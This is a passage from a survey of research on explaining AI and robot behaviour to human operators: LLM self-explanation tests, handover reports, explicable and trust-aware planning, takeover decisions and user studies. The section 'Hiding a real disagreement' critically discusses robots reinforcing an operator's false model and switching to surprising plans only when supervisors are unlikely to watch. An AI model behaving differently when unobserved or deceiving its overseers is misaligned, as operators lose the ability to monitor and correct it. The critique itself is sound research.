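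Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a system that made mistakes in drawing diagrams. People used it less after seeing more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams didn't reduce their use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. An easy failure may still be a stronger warning, because it shows that the system's weaknesses don't match a person's sense of difficulty. An operator may need someone to point out this mismatch.

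### Testing explanations by prediction

Language models can describe their own behaviour in fluent prose, which can serve as a readable M_S if it predicts what the model does well enough. Researchers distinguish two tests of simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines *forward simulation* as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, and *counterfactual simulation* as predicting what the model will do when the input changes, given the original input, output and explanation.

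*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to also answer yes to "Do starfish swim?" If it answers no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

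They score explanations on two measures. *Precision* is the share of new cases in which the model does what the explanation led the reader to expect. *Generality* is how varied those cases are, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity to each other. An explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question may be precise but isn't very useful.

Precision is easy to calculate for yes-or-no answers but not for longer texts, since nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split each explanation into small units and count how many appear in the new output:

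precision = (units of the explanation found in the new output) / (all units of the explanation).

Suppose a model explains that its summary of a news article covers the main event, a quotation and the overall figures. It then summarises another article that contains all three, but the new summary mentions only the event and the quotation, so the precision for that article is 2/3. The measure uses only new cases to which the whole explanation applies.

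Student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for two tasks, summarising news and answering medical questions from the public. The model gave each explanation either before or after its answer.

| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, explained before answering | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explained afterwards | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, explained before answering | 0.52 | 0.20 |
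| Generality, explained afterwards | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Automatic tests of three other models showed the same gap between the tasks. One likely reason is that a small change in a medical question can justify a different answer. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise needs different advice if they mention just starting a high-caffeine supplement. The measurements were also less reliable for the medical task, where GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of explanations into units, compared with 96% for news.

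These figures measure how closely the model follows its own explanation, but not how much a person learns from it, because the annotators compared texts and didn't make predictions. Even without an explanation, most readers would expect a news summary to include the main event, so an explanation that states the obvious can score highly. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare the accuracy of predictions made with and without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this difference, which is negative when an explanation misleads.

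*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that all the models it evaluated gave explanations of themselves that helped another model predict their behaviour. It also found that a model's own explanations contained information that an outside observer couldn't supply.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by starting from strange behaviour in ordinary use. The paper's program, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour, suggests causes, and tests them by editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour recurs.

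In one case, a prompt to the model Gemma-3-27B contained a line of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and when CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had suggested a range that the code didn't implement. Like a contrast with a foil, this explanation identifies a change that would have produced the behaviour the user expected.

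Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to evaluate three tools that read a model's internal activity. A strong language model, the predictor, judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if the change was 15 points or less. None of the tools helped the predictor do better than reading the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's outputs described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

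That result concerns internal readings, so it doesn't contradict the positive finding about models' own explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompt not in the training data. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful to an operator, who may not know which edit to ask about.

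### Handing a task to an unknown successor

All these methods depend on someone's expectations, whether measured, estimated or assumed. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, argue that a system that writes handover reports should not try to model its reader. At the end of a shift, nobody may know who will take over. Nobody knows what the successor already knows, and the successor can't answer questions before the report exists. In their view, a model of this person would be an unverifiable estimate, and judging the resulting report would require further assumptions.

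One program reconciles the system's records with the outgoing worker's own report. It turns each source into a list of facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1", and matches the lists. It marks each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict. It also removes facts that later events have made outdated. For example, if the worker writes that Lily needs medicine but the log shows a later delivery, the program removes the need. A language model then writes the final report from the resulting list.

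Bishop and colleagues tested this with a game loosely based on nursing. Thirteen students each spent ten minutes fetching items and carrying messages for five patients, with an interruption halfway through, and then wrote a report for a successor. The researchers paired each report with a log of the student's movements and deliveries. Neither source was complete, and the log left out what the patients said.

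The researchers calculated how much searching each report would save a person who knew nothing, and how much effort its false statements would waste. They did not have any successors play the game. The combined cost in the table is the remaining searching plus three times the misinformation cost. The figures are medians, and lower is better.

| Report | Misinformation cost | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
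| Written by the worker | 135.67 | 1,150.51 |
| From the log alone | 0 | 274.70 |
| Log and worker's report, reconciled | 45.67 | 370.21 |
| Log and worker's report, summarised directly | 180.0 | 773.20 |

Reconciling the sources saved significantly more searching than using either one alone. Asking the same language model to summarise both sources directly saved a similar amount of searching but produced about four times as much misinformation. Reconciling still kept some of the worker's mistakes about things that couldn't be checked against the log, so the log alone has the best combined score, although that ranking depends on the researchers' choice to give misinformation triple weight.

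Reconciled summaries lost their advantage over direct ones when a stronger language model, GPT-5.6-terra, replaced GPT-4.1-mini. Their combined cost was 233.20, compared with 203.20 for direct summaries. Bishop and colleagues describe this comparison as untested in their discussion section, although they report it in their results. They still see value in a record that shows where each fact came from, even if a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. Their scoring also leaves out the advice in the workers' reports, such as to concentrate on one patient at a time, which made up 35% of the clauses on average.

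One reply to the argument about verification, from work on modelling recipients, is that a method for estimating people's beliefs can be tested on other people, even though its estimate for a particular stranger may be impossible to check in advance. The warehouse study tested its decision tree on answers the tree had not learned from, and Tang and colleagues compared predicted rankings with people's own. A system with no information about its reader can also choose a conformant explanation, which works for every model of the reader the system considers possible.

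When checked, estimates of what users expect sometimes turn out to be bad. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) compared the expectations that users expressed with those that language models predicted. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average. The best model covered only about 40% of them, even when the models could make many more guesses. The models did better on organisation and presentation than on practical or legal requirements.

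The errors can also be consistently biased in one direction. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expect different responses to the same query from an AI than from another person. The models' assumptions about users matched what people want from each other, so the models overestimated how much users were seeking validation. Poor estimates are a reason to ask the operator or to say more, but measuring their errors also shows that the estimates can be tested.

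Bishop and colleagues also make assumptions about the reader. They score each fact by how much searching it would save a successor who knows nothing. For someone who worked the previous shift, much of the report would be redundant, and the most useful item might be the one thing that had changed. Their argument is strongest when the successor is unknown and much weaker when the same operator supervises a system every day and can answer questions.

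### Describing a new version in words

An operator who receives a new version of a language model needs to know what has changed. In the handover study, direct summaries from GPT-4.1-mini needed an extra reconciliation step to control false statements, but those from its replacement, GPT-5.6-terra, did slightly better without it. Bishop and colleagues warn that anyone who builds on a hosted model, which the provider may update without notice, has to repeat such tests for each version.

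An operator can see from a list of test scores that something changed, but not where. One way to find out is D5, a method that describes in words how two collections of texts differ. Stringham and colleagues adapted it to find a model's weaknesses by contrasting questions the model got wrong with questions it got right. An evaluator could describe an update by contrasting the questions on which the new version does worse than the old one with the rest.

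Their 2025 results give some idea of how far to trust the descriptions. In tests on known weaknesses, D5 averaged between 2.40 and 3.43 out of 5 across seven combinations of model and test. A language model that was simply shown all the errors scored higher on six of the seven. Giving D5 the tested model's reasoning as well usually made its descriptions worse or no better. These tests covered one model at a time. Comparing versions may be harder, since most answers will be the same and the few that changed may have little in common.

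CHIVE suggests a stricter check on such a description. If someone claims that a new version no longer relies on the names of inputs when it reads code, an evaluator can rename the inputs and compare how often the names mislead each version. A full investigation with CHIVE costs about $1 to $2, so a developer could check many claimed changes before passing them on. The operator would then receive a claim supported by an experiment, with an example to try.

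### What a sample of differences leaves out

A program could test every combination of model differences for Fetch, but an evaluator of a learned system can only compare behaviour on the cases they try.

Suppose two versions of a model behave differently in 1% of cases. If an evaluator compares them on n randomly chosen cases, the chance of seeing no difference is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 cases and 5% for 300. If a difference affects only one case in 10,000, 300 comparisons would miss it 97% of the time, and it might still be the difference that matters most for safety. These figures apply only if the operator's future cases resemble the sample. If the operator starts using the model for something new, even a large sample may be of little help in predicting how the versions will differ there.

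Language models perform unevenly, so it is risky for operators to predict how one will handle a task from how it handled similar ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that a language model can answer one prompt correctly and fail on another that looks much the same. Its theoretical model assumes that users can't see at first where these failures are. Good average performance can then hide the location of the failures, which users need to know.

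The five clips in a DISAGREEMENTS summary show where the agents differ most, but not how often they differ. The algorithm also compares only states that one of the agents reaches during the simulations, so it may miss a rare emergency. Showing only the largest differences can even make the better policy look worse. If a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 5 points less on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but the user will see only the eighteenth.

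Experiments on prompts have similar gaps. CHIVE can show that renaming two inputs removes an error, but it may leave other causes untested. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of its written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely on the measured effect of each edit instead. Their main evaluation also leaves out behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as when a small change in wording makes a story's heroine Anna instead of Sarah. Including those cases didn't change their conclusions about the tools, but operators will encounter such behaviour in practice.

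A description of differences is easier to use safely if it states how many cases the evaluator compared, how the evaluator chose them, and how many showed the same behaviour in both versions. An operator can then tell whether their task was among the cases tested. If it wasn't, the lack of a reported difference gives them little reason to expect the old behaviour.

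## Deciding whether to explain, and when

A system can do what its operator expects instead of following a better plan and explaining it. Planning researchers call this *explicable behaviour*. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), a robot looks for a plan close to what the operator expects. The paper suggests this approach for non-expert observers who have only a rough idea of how the robot behaves.

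Fetch can't do this for its delivery, because the three-action plan its operator expects would fail at the move. The rescue robot often can, by following a worse plan. Its designer has to decide how much worse a plan the robot should accept to spare the commander an explanation.

### Weighing the plan against the explanation

Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, describe a compromise that weighs the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation and how unexpected the plan remains. If each correction costs *c* to communicate, the robot chooses the plan π and explanation E with the lowest value of

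C(π, M_S) + c × |E| + β × [C(π, M_O + E) − C\*(M_O + E)].

The last bracket is the remaining surprise, which is how much more the plan costs than the best plan in the operator's updated model, and β is its weight. A plan that still looks impossible to the operator has infinite surprise, so the robot must at least explain why the plan can work.

An example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* shows how the choice depends on *c*. The robot's best route costs 80. To justify it, the robot has to tell the commander that a passage they think is on fire is clear, and that the corridor they expected it to use is blocked. A route through a door costs 100. The commander thinks the door is locked but will see the robot open it, so the robot only has to tell them that the corridor is blocked. It could also take this route and say nothing, leaving the commander to wonder why it avoided the corridor. Suppose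 this surprise carries a penalty of 60.

| Option | Formula | *c* = 1 | *c* = 30 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route, two corrections | 80 + 2*c* | 82 | 140 | 280 |
| Door route, one correction | 100 + *c* | 101 | 130 | 200 |
| Door route, no correction | 100 + 60 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

The robot should take its best route and explain it fully if the penalty for a correction is below 20. If the penalty is between 20 and 60, it should take the door route and mention the corridor. Above 60, it should take the door route without saying anything.

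Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, use a stricter version that allows no remaining surprise. Their program, MEGA, minimises

|E| + α × [C(π, M_S) − C\*(M_S)],

where a higher α makes the robot less willing to accept a worse plan. This is the same trade-off with α = 1/*c*, so the switch at *c* = 20 corresponds to an α of 0.05. With α at 0, MEGA picks whichever plan needs the shortest explanation, however costly the plan is. With a high enough α, it picks an optimal plan. If several plans are optimal, it takes the one that is easiest to explain, so its explanation can be shorter than the MCE for a plan chosen without regard to explanation.

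### What balancing saves

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people who played the commander in a rescue game. Participants saw a map and a route, and earned points for correctly judging whether the route was the best one. They could give up a few points to get an explanation.

| | Robot's best plan | Balanced plan | Expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrections | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
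| Average cost of the plan | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |

Moving from the best plan to the balanced one reduced the number of corrections by 1.5 on average and raised the plan's cost by 3 units. Avoiding the last correction raised the cost by another 7.5 units. These differences are approximate because the averages come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that giving one well-chosen correction can be much better than giving none.

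Participants asked for explanations about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's best plans, and less often for expected plans. This makes sense, because a balanced plan looks wrong until the robot gives its one correction. So balancing shortens the explanation, but people still ask for one. The evidence is thin, because this comparison includes only 12 responses to balanced plans and 13 to expected ones. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which wanted explanations much more than the other, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person.

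Finding a balanced plan can take a long time. On six test problems, an approximate version of MEGA took 1 to 45 seconds when the models had two differences, and 53 to 5,576 seconds when they had ten. But the robot does this work before it acts, so the operator doesn't have to wait after asking a question. In the exact version, one search is enough for every value of α.

### Telling as part of the plan

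*Expectation-Aware Planning* treats each correction as an action with its own cost. Fetch's delivery then has five actions: tell the operator that moving requires a tucked arm, pick up the block, tuck, move, and put it down. An ordinary planner can therefore select corrections and physical actions together.

To do this, the program keeps two versions of every fact, one for what is true and one for what the operator believes. The robot can take a physical action only if the action is possible in M_S and the operator believes it is possible. Each difference between the models has a switch that turns on when the operator is told about it. Suppose a commander thinks the robot can drive over debris, but it needs a clear path. Telling the commander about this need turns on the switch, and from then on they expect the robot to drive only where they believe the path is clear.

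Physical actions can change beliefs too. When the robot opens the door, the program updates both the door's state and the commander's belief that it was locked. A designer has to specify which actions reveal which facts, and the method works only if the commander is watching and draws the intended conclusion. The planner can place a correction anywhere in the plan, but the paper suggests giving any correction about an action before the robot first uses it.

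This translation ensures only that the plan looks possible to the operator. For the plan to also look optimal, the program must check that the operator's updated model contains no better plan. With this check, the method solved 39 of 75 benchmark problems, compared with 22 for the approximate version of MEGA. Most of the advantage came from one domain, Elevator, where it solved all 15 problems and MEGA solved one.

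### Spreading an explanation over the task

A robot with several corrections to give can give each one when it is needed. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a voice assistant on a morning when its owner has no coffee beans, an early meeting and a broken car. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, and the car when it is time to call a taxi.

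Their method compares the robot's plan with the one the operator expects and finds the first action where they differ. It explains just enough to make the plans agree up to that point, then looks for the next disagreement. They tried three versions:

- The first requires everything the robot has done so far to keep making sense, so a later correction must not undo an earlier one.
- The second requires only the next action to make sense, on the assumption that a busy operator won't look back.
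- The third resembles the first but accepts the robot's actions if they match the start of *any* optimal plan in the operator's model.

The researchers recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk to supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. The introduction participants received left out some facts about the rover, such as that it has to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Two were random, and the rest belonged to the rover's plan. The results cover the 94 people whose responses the researchers considered valid.

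| Explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| MCE, all at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| MCE, split up at random | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Spread out, all past actions make sense | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Spread out, next action makes sense | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Spread out, any optimal plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The three versions of the method did significantly better than the two MCE conditions on both measures, and participants reported a lower workload. Splitting the MCE at random made the results worse, so the benefit came from giving each fact at the right time, not merely from giving fewer facts at once. The experiment shows that well-timed explanations reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show whether they help people notice real faults, because the analysis excluded responses that missed the two random actions.

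### Choosing the order

Presenting facts in a bad order can make an operator change their mind repeatedly, even if they eventually hear all of them. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Amy suggests a trip to an outlet shop. Monica replies that the car is ready, then that the rain will soon stop, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. The first two facts encourage Amy to plan the trip, and she has to abandon the plan when she hears the third.

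Their method assumes that people replan after each new fact, and that bigger changes of plan take more effort. If a fact changes the listener's model from M to M′, its estimated effort is

ρ(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + θ₂ψ₂(M, M′) + …,

where each ψ measures one kind of change, such as how many actions in the listener's plan are different, and each θ is its weight. The program learns the weights from the order in which people explain things to others. It then chooses the order with the least total effort.

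In one study, people chose the order in which to tell someone trapped in a damaged office about fires and other problems. The learned weights correctly predicted 23 of 27 responses to new scenarios. In a second study, participants had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant after learning which locations were dangerous.

| Order of the facts | Found the correct route | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
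| Learned | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The learned order significantly reduced workload. The evidence for better decisions is weaker, because a gap as large as that between 26 of 27 and 41 of 48 could easily arise by chance. The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, excluding people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slowed people down, the time limit would have excluded some of the people most affected by that order.

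### Which part of the plan to mention first

Sometimes an operator has no particular misconception and just wants to know what the robot is doing. The usual answer is to list its actions in order, but the first few may reveal little about its plan. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), the robot begins with the actions that best distinguish its plan from the others the user considers possible.

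The *information gain* of a statement *o* is how much it raises the probability that the user assigns to the robot's real plan and beliefs:

log P(real plan and beliefs | *o*) − log P(real plan and beliefs).

Suppose the user thinks four plans are equally likely. If all four pass through the central corridor, "I will go to the central corridor" gives the user no information. If only one leaves by the bottom door, "I will leave by the bottom door" identifies the plan and provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The most informative actions are often those that directly achieve the goal, so they tend to come late in the plan.

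In one study, ten people each imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and tried to identify its goal from three options as it revealed more of its plan. When the robot gave the most informative actions first, participants were right 85% of the time after hearing about two actions, or 20% of the plan. They needed to hear about half the plan to do as well when the robot listed its actions in reverse, and almost all of it when the robot listed them in order.

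The method is useful for telling an operator what the robot intends to do, but not necessarily for explaining why. The participants knew the layout and where all the objects were, so the study didn't test whether these statements can correct a mistaken model. If an operator thinks the bottom door is locked, hearing that the robot will leave through it may only puzzle them.

### Winning trust before taking shortcuts

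When an operator supervises the same robot repeatedly, its behaviour on one task affects how closely they watch it on the next. Zahedi and Sreedharan divide trust into levels and assume that an operator with more trust monitors the robot less. Acting as expected raises trust by one level. A surprising plan also raises trust if the operator isn't watching and later finds the task complete, but may lower it if the operator sees the plan. The robot chooses its strategy by weighing the cost of each plan against the risk that the operator will stop it.

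In their study, 79 participants supervised a robot for ten rounds, and in each round they could monitor it or earn extra points by labelling images. Under one policy, the robot followed the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and its own optimal plan at the two higher levels. By the last round, average trust was 0.74 under this policy, compared with 0.55 when the robot chose between the two plans at random and 0.39 when it always followed its optimal plan.

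The total cost, including time spent monitoring, averaged 156 under this policy and 3,170 when the robot always acted as expected. One task probably accounts for most of this gap. At the highest level of trust, the expected plan cost 500 and the optimal plan cost 19, so six rounds at that level would add about 2,900 to the gap. The study is therefore better evidence for the general strategy than for the size of the reduction.

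### Operators who can take over

An operator who can stop a system needs to know when to do so. Menkes, Amir and Hallak note in their 2024 workshop paper, *You just can't go around killing people*, that an agent may act badly or even dangerously if the operator never takes over, and is of little use if the operator takes over too often.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) formulates this in full as a decision problem. At each step, the operator can stop the agent and control it for a fixed number of steps, which incurs a fixed penalty. Taking over is worthwhile only if the operator would improve the outcome by more than that penalty. The operator therefore has to predict what the agent will do and recognise where they could do better.

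Explaining every situation as it arises may take too long for someone supervising a moving car. Menkes and colleagues instead show the operator a few clips beforehand. One way to choose the clips is to train a program to imitate the agent from a candidate set, then test how well it predicts the agent's actions *a* in other states *s*:

score = average of log P(*a* | *s*).

A high score means the clips contain enough information to predict the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Testing every possible set would take too long, so the program repeatedly combines good sets to look for better ones.

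The researchers tested this on 160 people with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes but could only accelerate or only brake in the leftmost lane. Each participant watched five clips and then answered questions about which of two situations they would take over in. People who had seen a high-scoring set of clips did significantly better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

This shows that good clips can help people recognise where an agent needs help. It doesn't show whether people would take over too often or too rarely, because every question asked them to choose one of the two situations. A good predictive score can also fail to reflect how people interpret the clips. In a pilot study, participants who saw a collision tended to associate that agent with collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

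*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the operator information about the current situation instead. It classifies each state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and explains which actions are safe. For example, it might explain that braking is the only safe action because an obstacle is less than 5 metres away, and that keeping the same speed would also be safe if the obstacle were farther away. An operator who wants more detail can see where an unsafe action might lead. The method needs a model of the environment and a definition of safety, and its warnings may be wrong if either is wrong.

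### Hiding a real disagreement

The main objection to explicable behaviour is that it can hide an error that operators need to discover in their model of the system. When the system surprises them, they learn that their model may be wrong. If it acts as they expect, they don't get that warning, and the error remains.

In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) assume that an operator considers several models of the agent, plus the possibility that none of them is right. They call behaviour explicable if it keeps the probability of that last possibility low.

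Suppose a commander is 95% sure of their model of the robot and sees a 5% chance that it is wrong in some unknown way. Under their model, the expected route has a probability of 0.5 and the surprising route has a probability of 0.0001. If the model is wrong, they have no idea what the robot will do, so they give each route a probability of 0.01. Seeing the surprising route raises the chance they give to the model being wrong from 5% to 84%. Seeing the expected route lowers it to 0.1%, even though the model is in fact wrong.

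Sreedharan and colleagues accept that this can count as deception, since it reinforces a false model, and offer two replies. The first is that it is a white lie, intended only to make the interaction easier. That still leaves the commander with a wrong map. The second is to let the robot choose only among plans that are optimal in M_S and pick the one closest to what the operator expects. The robot then misleads only by omission, and its plan is no worse. This helps when several plans are optimal, but not in the rescue example if the 80-cost route is the only optimal one.

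The objection is stronger when the system's behaviour depends on how closely the operator is watching. In a Mars rover demonstration, Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot switches to the surprising plan only at the highest level of trust, when its supervisor will probably not see it, so the supervisor's trust is based on plans the robot no longer uses.

Zahedi and Sreedharan reply that full trust is acceptable if the robot's model is correct, because the robot will still achieve its goal. If the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't encourage more trust than it deserves. This makes sense when the robot can estimate its own chance of error, but a robot that underestimates that chance will set the penalty too low.

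Explaining early may also be more worthwhile than a calculation for one task suggests. In the rescue example, when each correction costs 30, the door route is better for a single trip, with a total cost of 130 compared with 140 for the best route. But if the robot makes the trip twice and the commander remembers the corrections, the best route costs 80 + 60 + 80 = 220 and the door route costs 100 + 30 + 100 = 230, so it is better to correct the commander's map at the start.

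## Testing the explanation on operators

Correcting the commander's map early helps only if the commander understands and remembers the correction. In two 2018 studies that used the same 12 rescue maps, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people understand such corrections. Participants in one study wrote explanations, and participants in the other received them.

### How people explain a robot's route

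Each explainer played the robot and saw the true map, with the robot's route on it, next to a teammate's map that showed some of the rubble in the wrong places. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best available. Twelve people received only this instruction, and another ten also had to use as little information as they could. The researchers then checked whether each set of marks matched an explanation that their algorithms would have produced.

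The 12 people who could explain freely mostly gave the full difference, while the ten who had to be brief mostly gave MCEs. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked. They suggest that the first group had little reason to, since the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit. The result supports minimal explanations where communication is limited, but people seem happy to give the whole list when it is short.

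Before the task, the researchers showed participants how to mark changes on a map, so the study doesn't show whether people would have thought of model differences unprompted. A few participants went beyond the marks anyway, comparing the route with particular alternatives or adding up the cost of each. Others left out facts that the teammate would discover by watching. If the robot drives through a corridor that the teammate thinks is blocked, the teammate can work out that it is clear, so an explanation given afterward can be shorter than one given before.

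Most of the free group agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their routes, but they were less confident that the changes were sufficient, and many added written explanations. Confidence was lower among those who had to be brief. Yet the same paper's summary table reports broad agreement that model reconciliation was both necessary and sufficient. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati repeat that summary in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* without mentioning the doubts. The detailed results are a better guide than the summary, and they suggest that a list of corrections often needs some accompanying reasoning.

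### How people judge a robot's route

In the other study, the rescue game, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely one that worked. Each saw 12 maps, which they knew might differ from the robot's. Explanations appeared as changes to their own map.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Judge the route correctly | +50 |
| Judge it incorrectly | −20 |
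| Ask for an explanation | −5 |
| Skip the map | 0 |
| Accept a route that cannot work | −400 |

Every route in the game worked. The researchers announced the 400-point penalty only to discourage guessing. Participants earned $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

On six of the maps, everyone saw the robot's optimal plan, and those who asked for an explanation randomly received an MCE, a plan patch or the full difference. On the other six, some participants instead saw the plan they would have expected or a balanced plan. Since an ordinary plan patch is empty for these maps, the researchers used a version that showed the route worked and addressed one alternative the commander might expect. This left another route looking better than the robot's on some maps, and the paper gives their number as four in one place and five in another.

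An answer counted as correct if it followed from the corrected map. After an MCE or the full difference, the correct answer was always that the route was the best. After an inadequate plan patch, the correct answer was that the route worked but might not be the best, even though it was the best on the robot's map. The study therefore tested whether people could reason from the corrections they received, which is slightly different from testing whether they learned the truth about the route.

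Chakraborti and colleagues report that people were "overwhelmingly" able to choose correctly with all three kinds of explanation, including on the maps where the plan patch was inadequate. They chart the accuracy for each kind but give no percentages in the text.

High accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because "the best" was usually the right answer. A participant who gave that answer after every explanation of the robot's optimal plan would be right every time with an MCE or the full difference, and on seven or eight of the 12 maps with a plan patch. If the three kinds of explanation were equally common, this participant's overall accuracy would be 86% to 89%. Only the inadequate plan patches can distinguish this participant from a careful one. Together, the 27 participants could have seen at most 36 to 45 of these patches on average, and excluding those who never asked for an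 explanation lowers that number further.

The analysis of accuracy left out people who didn't ask for an explanation. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues explain that someone who doesn't ask may have a different map in mind from the one on the screen, in which case the method's assumptions don't hold for them. Excluding these people is reasonable in a test of the theory, but a deployed system will also have operators whose beliefs it has estimated wrongly, and the study doesn't show how they would fare. It also doesn't compare people who received an explanation with similar people who did not, so it can't show how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

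The studies also left out MMEs, so they didn't test the protection against later facts on people.

### Who asks for an explanation

Participants acting as commanders often didn't request an explanation when they should have. They made no request about 40% of the time when a plan was not optimal on their own map, and they made one about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on it.

The scoring helps explain the unnecessary requests. A correct answer earned 70 points more than an incorrect one, so giving up five points for an explanation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Someone who asked on all 12 maps and judged every route correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540, just enough for the top bonus. The researchers likewise attribute the requests to the cautious play that the game encouraged and to the difficulty of finding the best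 route on a map.

The missing requests matter more for a deployer. The researchers attribute them to people's limited ability to make inferences. A commander who doesn't notice the shorter route has no reason to ask about it. Some may also have assumed the robot had a good reason for its choice, since they knew its map might be newer, although the researchers found no sign that people asked less as their trust grew.

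These rates are rough. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019) analyses the same game and puts the missing requests at 20% to 25%. Its figures come from two maps and 54 responses, and "almost a third" of its 13 responses to expected plans is only about four. It also gives a total of 382 responses, whereas 27 people with 12 maps each would produce 324. Even at the lower estimate, a system that explains itself only on request would often give no explanation when its operator's map was wrong, so an operator's silence is poor evidence that a plan makes sense to them.

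### Do people change only what the explanation corrects?

The guarantee for an MCE depends on the operator changing no beliefs beyond those the explanation corrects. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, tested whether people revise their beliefs that sparingly. They gave 62 people nine everyday puzzles, such as this one:

- If people are worried, they find it difficult to concentrate.
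- If people are worried, they have insomnia.
- Alice was worried.
- In fact, Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate.

By the researchers' definition, the minimal way to resolve the contradiction is to conclude that Alice wasn't worried, which keeps both general rules unchanged. But in 83% of the 499 explanations that the researchers could classify, people questioned a rule instead, for example by suggesting that people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when worried.

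In a second experiment, 60 people received explanations like this one, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of 313 classifiable responses, 92% went beyond the minimal change, and people changed 1.88 statements on average.

To measure the size of a revision, Vasileiou and Yeoh compare everything that follows from a person's beliefs before and after it. If Con(B) is the set of specific conclusions that follow from beliefs B, and B′ is the revised set of beliefs, then

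change = |Con(B) Δ Con(B′)| / |Con(B) ∪ Con(B′)|.

Suppose someone believes that Charlie and Diana are both worried and that worried people have insomnia. They then learn that Charlie has a coping strategy and sleeps well. If they make an exception for Charlie alone, three of the six relevant conclusions change, a proportion of 0.5. If they drop the rule, they also stop believing that Diana has insomnia, even though they learned nothing new about her, so four of the six change, a proportion of 0.67.

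A commander could do the same with a map. If told that one passage marked as blocked is open, they might correct only that passage, or they might decide that the whole blueprint is out of date and others marked as blocked could be open too. The robot's route would then look wasteful again, because a shorter route through one of those other passages would seem possible. If those passages really are blocked, even an MME wouldn't prevent this, because the commander's guess is false.

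The percentages probably overstate the problem. The definition of a minimal change excludes adding an exception to a rule, which most people would consider a small revision. In the second experiment, the explanations described exceptions, which encouraged people to change a rule. Puzzles like Alice's, where the new fact contradicts only one of the two rules, provide better evidence. Changing one statement would have been enough, but people changed about 1.7 on average. None of the puzzles involved a robot or a plan, so the size of the effect on a commander's map is unknown. A tester can measure it by asking participants to redraw their map after the explanation.

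### Choosing between equally small explanations

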